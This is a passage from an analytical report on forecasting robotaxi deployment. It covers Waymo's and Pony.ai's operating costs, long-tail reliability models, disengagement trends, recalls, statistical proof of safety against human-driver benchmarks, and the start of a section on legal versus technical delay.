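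It is less clear how often staff step in, because all seven companies questioned for *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) refused to disclose it. If the Californian rate of 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles had applied nationwide in February, Waymo would have had about 20,000 stops a week, with 36 minutes of paid staff time for each. Few stops can need that much time, so either the staff spend much of their time waiting or on other duties, or they give a lot of help that doesn't count as a stop.

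The rate in California was the same in the second and third quarters of 2026, even though rides fell and mileage rose. Hubbard concludes that the need for remote help grows with miles driven, so a car adds to costs even when it drives without passengers.

The next table puts these costs beside the price of the hardware. The cleaning and mapping figures are invented to show the likely size.

| Cost | Cents per mile driven | Assumptions |
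|---|---|---|
| Sensors and computer | Under 7 | Under $20,000 over 300,000 miles |
| Rest of the car | About 35 | $105,000 over 300,000 miles |
| Remote assistance | 6–9 | 70 staff on duty at $20–30 an hour |
| Cleaning and charging | About 4 | 20 minutes a day per car at $25 an hour |
| Mapping, 1,000 cars in the city | About 3 | $2.2 million, spread over the first year |
| Mapping, 50 cars in the city | About 63 | The same $2.2 million |

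Twenty minutes a day may not be enough for cleaning. In *Cleaning Up Poop* (Reist, 2026), a depot worker describes human faeces on the back seat, and a car in that state earns nothing until someone cleans it. The mapping figure assumes 25 cars with safety drivers, each working 16 hours a day for six months. This figure falls steeply as the service's fleet grows, so a small service can lose money in a city where a large one would not.

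Depots add costs for rent, chargers and the electricity supply, but there are no good public figures for these. Insurance costs depend mainly on the crash record. According to Pony.ai's stock exchange filing for the third quarter of 2026, insuring one of its newest robotaxis costs about 40 per cent as much as insuring a taxi with a driver, down from about 50 per cent in 2025. That reduction came from fewer or cheaper claims, so a forecaster could not have predicted it from part prices.

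### Miles without passengers

Only miles with a passenger bring in a fare, so the cost per passenger mile is the cost per mile driven divided by the share of miles with a passenger. If running a car costs $1 a mile, the increase in the share of Waymo's California miles driven empty between the second and third quarters of 2026 would have raised the cost per passenger mile from $1.70 to $1.92.

A $20,000 set of sensors and computers costs just under 7 cents per mile driven, or about 13 cents per passenger mile. Free hardware would therefore save Waymo less than the 22 cents it could save by returning to its second-quarter share of empty miles.

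Human-driven taxis also travel empty between fares, so adjusting only the robotaxi's costs would be wrong. The $2 for the driver is also a cost per mile driven. Comparing a taxi's cost per passenger mile with a robotaxi's cost per mile driven makes the robotaxi appear to cost little more than half what it does.

### Why the companies still lose money

Pony.ai lost $68.7 million from operations in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $44.6 million, although its cars may cover their own costs in two cities. Its operating expenses, mostly research and administration, were $76.6 million that quarter. This is about $28,000 per robotaxi, nearly the price of a complete Baidu RT6. The true figure per robotaxi is lower because some of the spending supports Pony.ai's trucks and other products.

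These expenses should fall as a share of revenue as the fleet grows, since they rose by only 3.1 per cent over the year while revenue rose by 75.2 per cent. But gross profit was about $8 million and would have to grow nearly tenfold to cover them at their present level. Pony.ai's rival WeRide is also expanding quickly and losing money, according to 东方财富网's *Robotaxi双子星三季报* (2026).

Waymo doesn't publish its own accounts. If it drove 4 to 6 million miles a week, the Other Bets loss was $26 to $39 per mile. Even if only half of that loss was Waymo's, sensors costing a few cents a mile made almost no difference to it. We can infer little from this about whether an ordinary ride makes money, since much of the spending goes on development and new cities.

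### A rule for deciding when cost binds

The rule is to set the price of the equipment to zero, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether any decision would change.

1. If the car still needs a safety driver, equipment cost is not binding on first service, unless it seriously limits the number of test cars.
2. If the system works without a driver, and the company has its safety evidence and permits but keeps the cars off the road, work out the cost of equipping a small fleet. Cost binds first service if the company cannot afford that fleet, or would launch it only with cheaper equipment.
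3. If a driverless service is already open, cost binds scale when free equipment would turn a loss on each additional car into a profit, or would persuade lenders and partners to pay for many more cars.
4. If none of these decisions changes, equipment cost binds neither, and the forecaster should look for another barrier.

The first test applies to Waymo before 2020. Free equipment might have sped up its testing somewhat, but the car would still have needed a driver. Pony.ai in 2025 is a plausible case of hardware cost limiting fleet size, because its driverless service was already open and the cheaper cars reached break-even shortly before the fleet expanded.

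Waymo in late 2026 is closer to the fourth case. If sensors and computers were free, it would save about 13 cents per passenger mile, or 2 to 4 per cent of its estimated fare. The price of the whole car could still limit its growth, so a forecaster would need to track the cost of vehicles, assembly and borrowing.

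## Estimating reliability in rare situations

Even free sensors would not have let Waymo remove its safety drivers before 2020, because the software could still fail in rare situations. Demonstrations seldom reveal such failures. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving AI work from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that a Google car had given him a perfect drive around Palo Alto in about 2014. He thought at the time that the product was very close. Waymo opened to everyone in the Phoenix suburbs about six years later.

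A car that drives well nearly all the time saves little money if it still needs a safety driver, who costs the same whether they intervene once a month or on every trip. *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, an essay on LessWrong, gives the example of a car that needs a human to prevent an accident on one trip in a hundred. At Waymo's 2026 volume of roughly half a million rides a week, humans would have to prevent about 5,000 accidents a week.

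### A model of the long tail

In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, compares the long tail of rare situations to a lottery. Records of a million tickets would probably contain no million-dollar prize, and a large set of driving data can lack severe crashes for the same reason.

A rare situation may be an unusual combination of ordinary things. A car should stop at a stop sign on a fixed pole and go once the way is clear, even if a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole. But if a construction worker is holding the sign, the car has to wait until the worker turns it around. Any training set will contain people, poles and stop signs, but it may have few examples of a worker holding a stop sign.

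A simple model relates failures to experience:

F(E) = F₀ (E/E₀)^(−a)

F is the number of failures per mile, E is the distance driven so far, and F₀ and E₀ are their starting values. The formula is Wright's law with distance driven in place of production and failures per mile in place of cost. If a is 0.5, cutting failures per mile to a tenth requires driving 100 times the distance, because 100^(−0.5) is 0.1.

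An exponent of 0.5 would result if engineers fixed each hazard the first time a car met it, and the k-th most common hazard turned up at a rate proportional to 1/k². Cars would then have to drive a distance proportional to k² to meet hazard k, so driving 100 times as far would take them only ten times further down the list of hazards. The combined rate of the remaining hazards would fall to about a tenth of its earlier value. If rare hazards made up more of the total, the exponent would be lower.

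| Exponent a | Fall in failure rate per doubling of experience | Experience needed for ten times the reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10 times |
| 0.7 | 38% | 27 times |
| 0.5 | 29% | 100 times |
| 0.2 | 13% | 100,000 times |

How long a company takes to become ten times as reliable depends on how fast its fleet grows. With an exponent of 0.5, a company with one year's experience needs another 99 years if it drives the same distance every year, or 6.6 years if its total mileage doubles every year.

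### Koopman's ceiling and Karpathy's nines

Koopman thinks even this model may be too optimistic. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he argued that companies might never reach acceptable safety by repeatedly driving until something fails and then fixing it, because there are too many different surprises. A car would also need to detect that it was in an unfamiliar situation and stay safe while it worked out what to do.

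The model assumes that every fix works and that no new hazards appear. In a later essay, Koopman questions both assumptions. Extra training sometimes fails to remove a fault. Koopman speculates that this happens because newer systems use a single learned model for the whole task, from sensor data to steering, which makes it hard to find the data that will correct one fault. Roads and local customs also keep changing. If new hazards arrive as fast as engineers remove old ones, the failure rate levels off and more driving won't lower it.

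Karpathy describes progress as a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90 per cent of the time has reached the first nine, 99 per cent is the second, and each further nine takes about as much work as the one before. He guessed that Tesla had gone through two or three nines in his five years there. Constant work per nine is consistent with a model in which each nine takes 100 times as much experience as the last if experience grows exponentially, or if better methods let engineers learn more from each mile.

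Karpathy's two or three nines in five years is one nine every 1.7 to 2.5 years. Keeney's trend for Google, a tripling every year, gives one every 2.1 years. Karpathy, who says self-driving is far from finished, and Keeney, who expected a launch in 2019, had seen about the same rate of progress. They differ on how many nines a car needs. At Keeney's rate, miles between failures would rise from 5,000 to 50,000 by about 2019 and to 50 million by about 2025.

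### Disengagements as a predictor

A forecaster might extrapolate reliability instead of component prices, as Keeney did with disengagements. California required companies to report disengagements every year, so we can compare the forecast with what Waymo later reported. The middle column assumes steady growth to Keeney's 50,000 miles.

| Year | Path to Keeney's forecast (miles) | Waymo's reported miles per disengagement |
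|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 5,000 | 5,100 |
| 2017 | 11,000 | 5,600 |
| 2018 | 23,000 | 11,200 |
| 2019 | 50,000 | 13,200 |
| 2020 | – | 29,900 |
| 2021 | – | 8,000 |
| 2022 | – | 17,100 |
| 2023 | – | 17,300 |

In 2019 Waymo's figure was about a quarter of the forecast 50,000. It had grown by 37 per cent a year since 2016, and at that rate it would have reached 50,000 around 2024. The predicted launch date was only about a year out, even though it was based on this reliability forecast.

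These figures also give a rough estimate of the exponent. Google's cars had driven about 2 million miles on public roads by October 2016, and Waymo passed 20 million in January 2020. This tenfold increase in experience came with a 2.6-fold improvement, which implies an exponent of about 0.4, close to the model's 0.5. But the exponent is about 0.7 if the 2020 figure is used as the end point, and about 0.2 if the 2021 figure is used. Another tenfold improvement would require 27 times as much experience with an exponent of 0.7, and 100,000 times as much with an exponent of 0.2.

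Waymo's reliability score fell almost fourfold between 2020 and 2021, but its cars probably hadn't become less reliable. The company was doing more of its testing in San Francisco, where streets are busier than in the suburbs. A company can raise its score by repeatedly driving an easy road, and testing where it has the most to learn can lower it.

Companies also decide which takeovers they have to report, and a cautious safety driver takes over more often than a relaxed one. Forecasters, too, have to choose which disengagements to count. Keeney first counted only those in which Google's system detected its own failure, then added those in which the engineer took over without a warning.

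Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. In 2021 the start-up AutoX reported one disengagement in about 50,000 miles, six times the distance Waymo reported per disengagement. But with only one event, AutoX's true average could plausibly be anywhere from 9,000 to 2 million miles per disengagement. AutoX never opened a driverless service to the public in California.

A more useful reliability series would keep the roads and the definition of a failure fixed, and base each point on at least a few dozen failures. The forecaster should then calculate the date for several exponents and safety thresholds and publish the whole range. Even a good series may not apply to the next version of the software, because every update can invalidate earlier driving experience (Koopman, 2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*).

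### What went wrong in the deployed fleet

Once robotaxis run without a safety driver, there are no disengagements to count, but recalls and official investigations reveal some of the rare failures. A robotaxi recall usually means a software update or a new limit on where the cars may go. Waymo's failures are the best documented, partly because its cars drive the most.

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. In September 2025 a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for one, then drove round the front of it and past children who were getting off, according to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes the general fault as cars setting off again before the bus had turned off its lights or folded away its stop arm.

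Waymo updated the software on 17 November 2025 and said it believed the cars now did better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But the cars kept passing school buses illegally, and by mid-January the Austin school district had counted 24 violations, the latest only days earlier, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents, is examining two violations from that week.

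NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 because most of the reported violations came after the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The update may still have helped, since Waymo drove far more in the year after it than in the months before. Waymo says it has received no school-bus ticket since March 2026, St-Pierre reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). If the violations stopped then, the fix took about six months from the Atlanta incident, but violations can go unticketed.

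Waymo responded to flooding much faster. On 20 April 2026 an empty car in San Antonio detected water across a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed and drove in. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept the car away but nobody was hurt. That same day Waymo used weather limits and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that might flood. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed on 6 May, calls this an interim remedy and says Waymo was still developing the final one.

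Construction zones on freeways have been harder to handle. In April 2026 six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks. On 18 May seven in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes, because they failed to recognise the construction zone or prioritised avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day and began installing new software four weeks later. It started returning cars to freeways on 25 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), about a month before it resumed public freeway rides.

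The problem returned in the autumn. Rivers counts eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Waymo updated its software to reduce the risk on 6 November, before the last three incidents (Wilkins 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*), which suggests that the update was not enough. However, Potter dates a similar incursion by three cars to 5 November. If this was the same event, it happened before the update and would not show whether the update worked.

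California banned Waymo from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide. On 19 November it filed a recall over closed freeway lanes but had no remedy yet, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). It filed a second recall that day over how its cars respond to police officers directing traffic by hand. One car had followed an officer's signals, then crashed after something briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo had finished updating the software for this problem on 6 November, too recently to tell whether the fix works.

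Power cuts are a different kind of problem because they affect many cars at once. In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but some asked remote staff to confirm, and requests came faster than staff could answer them. Cars stood still in the street, and Waymo suspended its service. It later said it would give cars information about regional power cuts so that they could proceed with less help. Two months after the power cut, Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty for 3,000 cars. If one car in ten had asked for help at once, each person would have had about four requests to answer.

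In the two cases where Waymo acted within a day, it changed where the cars could drive. Changing how they drove took weeks or months, and the first attempts did not solve the problems with school buses and construction zones.

These failures are still rare per mile. Waymo had the 11 closed-lane incidents over 40 days, during which it drove roughly 23 to 34 million miles. That is one incident for every 2 to 3 million miles, though the rate per freeway mile was higher. An average American driver would take at least 150 years to drive that far, but the fleet averaged an incident every three or four days.

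A growing fleet can look less safe even as each car improves. In the long-tail model with an exponent of 0.5, doubling both total experience and weekly mileage cuts failures per mile by 29 per cent but raises failures per week by 41 per cent. A rising count of incidents in the news is therefore weak evidence that the software is getting worse.

### Whether learned driving shortened the tail

Optimists reply that old reliability trends understate current progress. Newer driving systems learn general patterns from recorded driving instead of relying on a rule for each situation, and one car's mistake can be used to improve every car in the fleet. Waymo's fleet is also gaining experience quickly. It passed 100 million driverless miles in July 2025 and had nearly 200 million by February 2026. If that total kept doubling every seven months, it would be 100 times as large in about four years.

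The speed of recent launches supports this view. Waymo took almost three years to add its second city, but added eight between January and September 2026, about one a month. If every city had its own long tail of rare situations, each launch should take about as long as the first. Much of what the cars learned in Phoenix and San Francisco evidently works elsewhere.

It is harder to say how many rare situations Waymo's cars still can't handle. A launch date shows when Waymo judged its cars ready for a particular service area, but not how often they fail. The company's $16 billion in new funding and its practice at launching may also have sped up the expansion. Its launch routine includes closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Most of the new services left out freeways, and only five of Waymo's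 15 metropolitan areas had freeway rides before the November ban.

Several of the failures also appeared soon after Waymo entered new territory. It opened in Austin and Atlanta in 2025, and its cars there began passing school buses that year. The flooded car was in San Antonio, where Waymo had not yet opened to everyone. Public freeway rides began in three areas in November 2025, according to CyberGuy's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*, and the first recorded construction-zone incident came five months later. A better test would compare failures per mile during each city's first few months. If learning has reduced failures in rare situations, cars in the later cities should fail less often from the start.

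Koopman's point about training also limits the optimists' argument. A system that learns everything in one model may handle more situations when first deployed but take longer to correct when it gets one wrong. The school-bus failures fit that description, although nobody outside Waymo knows whether the training method was the cause.

### Opening in an easier operating domain

A company can launch before its system handles every rare situation by avoiding the places and conditions where most failures happen. In an invented example, a car fails 50 times in a million miles, and 45 of those failures occur in snow, on flooded roads and in freeway construction zones, which make up a tenth of its mileage. If it avoids all three, it has 5 failures in 900,000 miles, one-ninth of the original rate. If the failure rate falls with accumulated mileage at an exponent of 0.5, achieving the same reduction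 through experience alone would take 81 times the mileage.

Operators have chosen easy operating domains from the beginning. Waymo started in the Phoenix suburbs, and Baidu started with a few cars in daylight. Keeney expected this, and suggested that the first services might open on college campuses or in dense cities. We would expect this pattern if reliability was the binding constraint, but it is not conclusive, because a company whose cars were already good enough would also start somewhere easy if it needed to collect statistical proof of their safety.

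Remote human assistants handle some of the remaining situations. Koopman calls current robotaxis a hybrid of computer and human driver, and thinks it will be a long time before they can do without the human. Remote assistance works only if the car detects when it needs help. Machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations, so a car that doesn't recognise a construction zone may not request help with it.

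Some hazards are also too common to exclude from the operating domain. An operator can avoid flooded roads and freeway works by closing certain routes, but school buses and police officers use the same streets as the passengers. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating on school-day mornings and afternoons, when the buses were running, and Waymo refused. Narrowing its domain this way would have meant losing rides at busy times of day.

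A forecast of first service should use the car's reliability in the easiest area with enough paying customers. A forecast of scale also has to cover the conditions that the first service left out, which can take much longer to handle reliably. In November 2026, Waymo was carrying passengers on city streets with nobody at the wheel, but on freeways it was testing with trained specialists in the driver's seat.

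## Working out how long it takes to prove safety

A robotaxi maker may be unable to prove that its cars are safer than human drivers, even if they are. Fatal crashes are so rare per mile that a small fleet will usually have none, whether its software is excellent or poor.

### The RAND calculation

In 2016 the research organisation RAND published *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock's estimate of how far driverless cars would have to drive to prove their safety. They used the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as their human benchmark. If a fleet has a death rate of λ per mile, its chance of covering n miles without a death is e^(−λn).

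A run without deaths is good evidence only if a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would be unlikely to manage it. The usual standard, 95 per cent confidence, sets that chance at 5 per cent, which gives

n = −ln(0.05) / λ = 3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

Any death along the way raises the number of miles a fleet needs to pass the same test, to about 435 million with one death and about 580 million with two.

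A modest improvement on human drivers takes far longer to show, because the test has to separate two similar rates. Suppose the fleet's death rate is 20 per cent lower than the human one. Over 5 billion miles there would be about 54 deaths at the human rate and 43 at the fleet's. Counts of that size vary by six or seven through luck, so the fleet has only an even chance of passing. The general formula is

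n = λ₁ × [(1.645 + z) / (λ₀ − λ₁)]²

λ₀ is the human rate, λ₁ is the fleet's rate, and z depends on how likely the fleet should be to pass. It is 0 for an even chance and 0.842 for an 80 per cent chance, which requires 11.3 billion miles. If the improvement is only 5 per cent, the answer rises to 215 billion.

Large improvements are much easier to show. A fleet with 80 per cent fewer deaths than human drivers would have an 87 per cent chance of passing after about 580 million miles. (That figure comes from exact probabilities, since the formula is unreliable when the expected number of deaths is very small.)

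Kalra and Paddock converted miles into years by assuming that each car drove day and night at 25 mph, or 219,000 miles a year. Waymo's cars averaged about 69,000 miles a year in early 2026, so the next table uses that lower figure.

| What the fleet has to show | Miles | 100 cars | 1,000 cars | 4,000 cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than humans, with no deaths | 275 million | 40 years | 4 years | 1 year |
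| Better than humans, if deaths are really 80% lower | 580 million | 84 years | 8 years | 2 years |
| Better, if deaths are really 20% lower (even chance) | 5 billion | 720 years | 72 years | 18 years |
| The same, with an 80% chance | 11.3 billion | 1,640 years | 164 years | 41 years |

Google had 55 test cars at the time, so Kalra and Paddock were right that no company could establish its cars' death rate by test-driving them before release. Fleets grow, though, so the first column shouldn't be read as a forecast, as it often is. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman estimated that Waymo would need perhaps 20 years without a death at its rate then of about 50,000 rides a week. Waymo reached that rate in May 2024 and, because its fleet kept growing, passed 275 million driverless miles about two years later.

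### Evidence that companies can collect before launch

Waymo recorded 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020, the year it opened its service to everyone there, according to company figures reproduced in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). A fleet ten times as deadly as human drivers would have had a 99 per cent chance of covering that distance without a death. Waymo had also driven 20 million test miles with safety drivers, but whenever a safety driver took over, engineers had to work out what the car would have done alone.

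Simulation lets engineers test a driverless car in dangerous situations many times. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, a Phoenix suburb, and put its own system in place of each driver. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about the crashes that people have, but not about those that only a robotaxi would have, such as crashes caused by misreading a construction zone. Closed tracks let engineers stage dangerous encounters with real hardware, but only a limited number.

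Companies combine this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In a hypothetical example, a company claims that its car can drive in one suburb without unreasonable risk. One of the supporting claims is that the car can cope with a child running out from behind a parked van. The evidence for this might be 10,000 simulated encounters, 50 track tests and a count of how often children run out on those streets. A reviewer can then challenge any part of the argument, for instance by asking whether the simulated children run like real ones.

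Waymo says its safety goal is "absence of unreasonable risk". By its own account, it divides possible hazards along several dimensions, sets acceptance criteria, and checks each new combination of software and hardware against them before release. The criteria cover the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour and the way the service operates. For collision avoidance, Waymo compares its system with a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the danger, which is a stricter standard than the average driver. Waymo has published the criteria, so outsiders can judge whether they are sensible, but they are less able to judge whether a given release met them.

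Staged release then limits the harm if the argument is wrong. If a fleet's death rate per mile were ten times that of human drivers, it would have a fatal crash about once a century at 74,000 miles a year, but every two or three weeks at 4 million miles a week. A small launch therefore needs less proof of safety, but it also produces very little evidence.

### Crash studies since launch

Testing a fleet's safety takes less driving when the outcome being measured is more common. The next table shows how far a fleet that really had 80 per cent fewer of each outcome would have to drive to have the same 87 per cent chance of passing. The first three rates are Waymo's estimates for human drivers on the city streets it uses, and the last is RAND's national rate.

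| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 | 1.7 million |
| Crash with an airbag deployed | 1.61 | 3.9 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 30 million |
| Death | 0.0109 | 580 million |

After 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, Waymo had significantly fewer injury and airbag crashes than its human benchmark. It also had no serious-injury crashes, but that mileage was too low to show that it has fewer of them than human drivers. Human drivers would have had only about 1.2 over the same distance, and a fleet no safer than them would have had none about 30 per cent of the time.

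*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (2023), by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, all at Waymo, covered 7.14 million driverless miles up to October 2023, three years after the public launch. It found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes and 55 per cent fewer police-reported crashes than the human benchmark. A follow-up, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles.

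Teoh and colleagues work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is independent of Waymo. Robotaxi companies had to report even trivial scrapes to the federal regulator, whereas human drivers leave many crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read the company's description of each crash and decided whether a reasonable person would have told the police. Of the 736 robotaxi crashes they kept for analysis, 22 per cent met or might have met that standard. Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymos, which had driven about 50 million miles.

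Waymo's latest figures, published in September 2026, run to the end of June and cover 271.3 million miles. They imply 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,024, and 3 serious-injury crashes where human drivers would have had 58. The Waymo intervals below are calculated from these counts, with the human benchmark treated as exact.

| Study | Outcome | Fewer than human drivers | 95% interval |
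|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues, 50 million miles | Police-reportable crashes | 68% | 60–75% |
| | Injury crashes | 81% | 68–89% |
| Waymo, 271.3 million miles | Injury crashes | 82% | 79–85% |
| | Airbag crashes | 82% | 77–86% |
| | Serious injury or death | 95% | 85–99% |

The estimates for particular types of crash are less certain than the totals. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymos were rear-ended 40 per cent less often than human-driven cars, but the interval runs from 65 per cent less to 3 per cent more. The estimated rate of crashes with cyclists was 19 per cent above the human rate, but it was based on only three crashes.

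### Disputes over the human benchmark

The intervals account for chance but not for a badly chosen benchmark. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues estimate 1.27. Part of the gap arises because Waymo adjusts for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that go unreported. Without that adjustment, the two benchmarks almost match in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but Waymo's is still 3.6 times as high in San Francisco.

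The rest probably comes from geography. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, whereas Waymo weights its benchmark towards the busy streets where its cars drive. Waymo's choice is fairer in principle, but it strongly affects the result because San Francisco accounts for more than half of the 1,024 expected crashes. Using the IIHS rate for San Francisco, plus the addition for unreported crashes, would lower Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes from 82 per cent to about 71 per cent.

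Empty cars also make driverless cars look safer in the injury figures, since nobody inside can be hurt. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty car. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that 66 per cent of human drivers' crashes injured someone, compared with 28 per cent of driverless cars' crashes. The figure rose to 44 per cent for driverless cars with someone inside, so empty cars explained about 42 per cent of the gap. If the empty Waymos in the IIHS study had injured people as often as the occupied ones, the 81 per cent reduction would be roughly 74 per cent. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes.

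Several critics object to using the average driver as the benchmark, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Koopman prefers a "careful and competent" driver who adapts to the setting, according to Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?*. In January 2026 a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. Koopman's standard would require the car to have already been going slowly enough for a chaotic school drop-off, however fast it braked. Waymo answers that the average driver is the right benchmark for measuring its effect on today's roads. That benchmark is correct for public health, but a car can beat the average and still make mistakes that a careful driver would not.

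Researchers can use a stricter benchmark by comparing driverless cars with newer human-driven cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an insurance study of 25.3 million Waymo miles. Bodily-injury claims were 92 per cent lower than for all human-driven vehicles and 90 per cent lower than for recent models with driver assistance.

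Comparisons with professional drivers have been less reliable. Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* reported that the city's taxis and ride-hailing cars were 14 times safer than its average driver and had a lower rate of deaths and serious injuries than Waymo. The researchers later retracted the safety analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data, according to an editor's note on Nessen's *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (2026). Professional drivers may still be safer than average, but the study no longer supports that claim.

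The data have other gaps. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven too few miles, and combines every version of its software. Other companies don't publish their mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates in the same way. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) says that, as a result, there is no common yardstick for safety claims. Even for Waymo, the IIHS researchers had to rely on the company's own mileage figures.

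### What the data on deaths can show

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles, within 2 per cent of RAND's 275 million, and at more than 4 million miles a week it passed that threshold in early July 2026. That does not complete the proof, because the threshold assumes no deaths. By early 2026 Waymos had been involved in two fatal crashes, according to The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, whose writer disclosed being married to a Google employee. In one, a speeding driver hit a line of cars that included a stopped Waymo. In the other, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and another car then struck and killed the rider.

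Neither death was clearly the Waymo's fault, but human death rates also include crashes in which a driver was blameless. A fair comparison counts both sides in the same way, but Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) compared miles per death for human drivers with miles per fatal crash for Waymo. A crash between two cars counts as one fatal crash for each of them, even if only one person dies. In its reply to Bloomberg, The Argument calculated that Americans drive about 80 million miles per death but only 56 million per involvement in a fatal crash.

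Koopman divides each death equally among the vehicles in the crash. This assigns Waymo 0.47 deaths over its first 127 million miles, compared with about 1.6 at the human rate. The difference is far too small to show whether Waymo is safer than human drivers.

The fatal-crash rate on city streets is a closer benchmark than the national rate. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or one every 45 million miles. At that rate, Waymo would have been in six fatal crashes by the end of June 2026. If it had still been in only two, a fleet with the human rate would do that well by luck about 6 per cent of the time, just above the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. That record would make a rate much higher than the human one unlikely, but it would not yet prove a lower one. Waymo also considers its mileage too small for a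 separate finding on deaths.

The Argument treats the injury and airbag results as enough evidence to expect fewer deaths too. That inference is reasonable, since crashes that kill people usually also deploy airbags. It would be wrong if the software had a rare fault that caused few minor crashes but many fatal ones.

### Using validation time in a forecast

Suppose a new operator starts with 50 cars in one city, each driving 69,000 miles a year, and its cars really are 80 per cent better than human drivers. If the fleet doesn't grow, it covers 3.45 million miles a year.

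| Outcome to prove | If the fleet stays at 50 cars | If it doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer injury crashes | 6 months | 5 months |
| Fewer serious-injury crashes | 9 years | 3 years |
| Fewer deaths | 168 years | 7 years |

These dates show when a service could publicly prove its safety, counting from when the service starts. A forecaster who treats them as launch dates will predict launches years too late. Waymo's first published comparison came three years after it opened to everyone in Phoenix, so statistical proof from driverless miles cannot have determined when it opened. Building the safety case may have delayed the opening, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

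Proof of safety has more influence on growth, because a larger fleet exposes more people to an undetected fault. Waymo expanded slowly until 2023 and quickly afterwards, which fits this account but would also fit its cars simply becoming more reliable.

Cruise's history supports only part of the argument. The company opened in San Francisco without statistical proof of safety, but this left it with little evidence to defend its safety record when one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023. It stopped operating after that crash. Teoh and colleagues found 41 driverless Cruise crashes that were or might have been serious enough to report to police, but they couldn't calculate a rate without mileage. Better data might not have saved the company, since California's regulators also concluded that it had been less than truthful about the pedestrian crash.

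Uber ended its programme before it had a driverless service, partly because one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018 with a safety driver on board. Argo also closed before launch, though Ford attributed the closure to the long wait for profits. A forecast of when a particular company will launch should therefore include a substantial chance that it never does. That chance is lower for a forecast of the first launch by any company, because only one has to succeed.

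## Separating legal delay from technical delay on the road

A company with a reliable car and good evidence of its safety may still need a permit. A state may legalise driverless cars years before anyone has one that works. The public sees no service in either case, so a forecaster has to work out whether the law or the technology delayed deployment.

### Measuring the gap after permission

We can separate legal delay from technical delay by recording when each place's rules first allowed a driverless service and when one opened. A long gap between the two dates suggests that technology or business caused the delay. The cause is probably legal if an operator has working cars and is waiting for a permit.

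The legal delay in a given place is the time between the date an operator's system was ready to drive there and the date the operator got permission, or zero if the system wasn't ready first. Outsiders can't observe when the system was ready, but they can set limits on the date. It was presumably ready by the day it launched there, and probably not before the same operator first ran driverless cars somewhere similar.

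"Permission" needs to be defined as carefully as "deployment". A testing permit may not allow a company to carry passengers, and a permit to carry passengers may not allow it to charge fares. A state with no relevant law may permit driverless cars by default. Waymo was testing cars with an empty driver's seat in Arizona in late 2017, months before the governor's order expressly allowed it.

| Place | Rules allowed it from | First driverless service | Gap |
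|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | March 2018 | October 2020 (Waymo) | 2 years 7 months |
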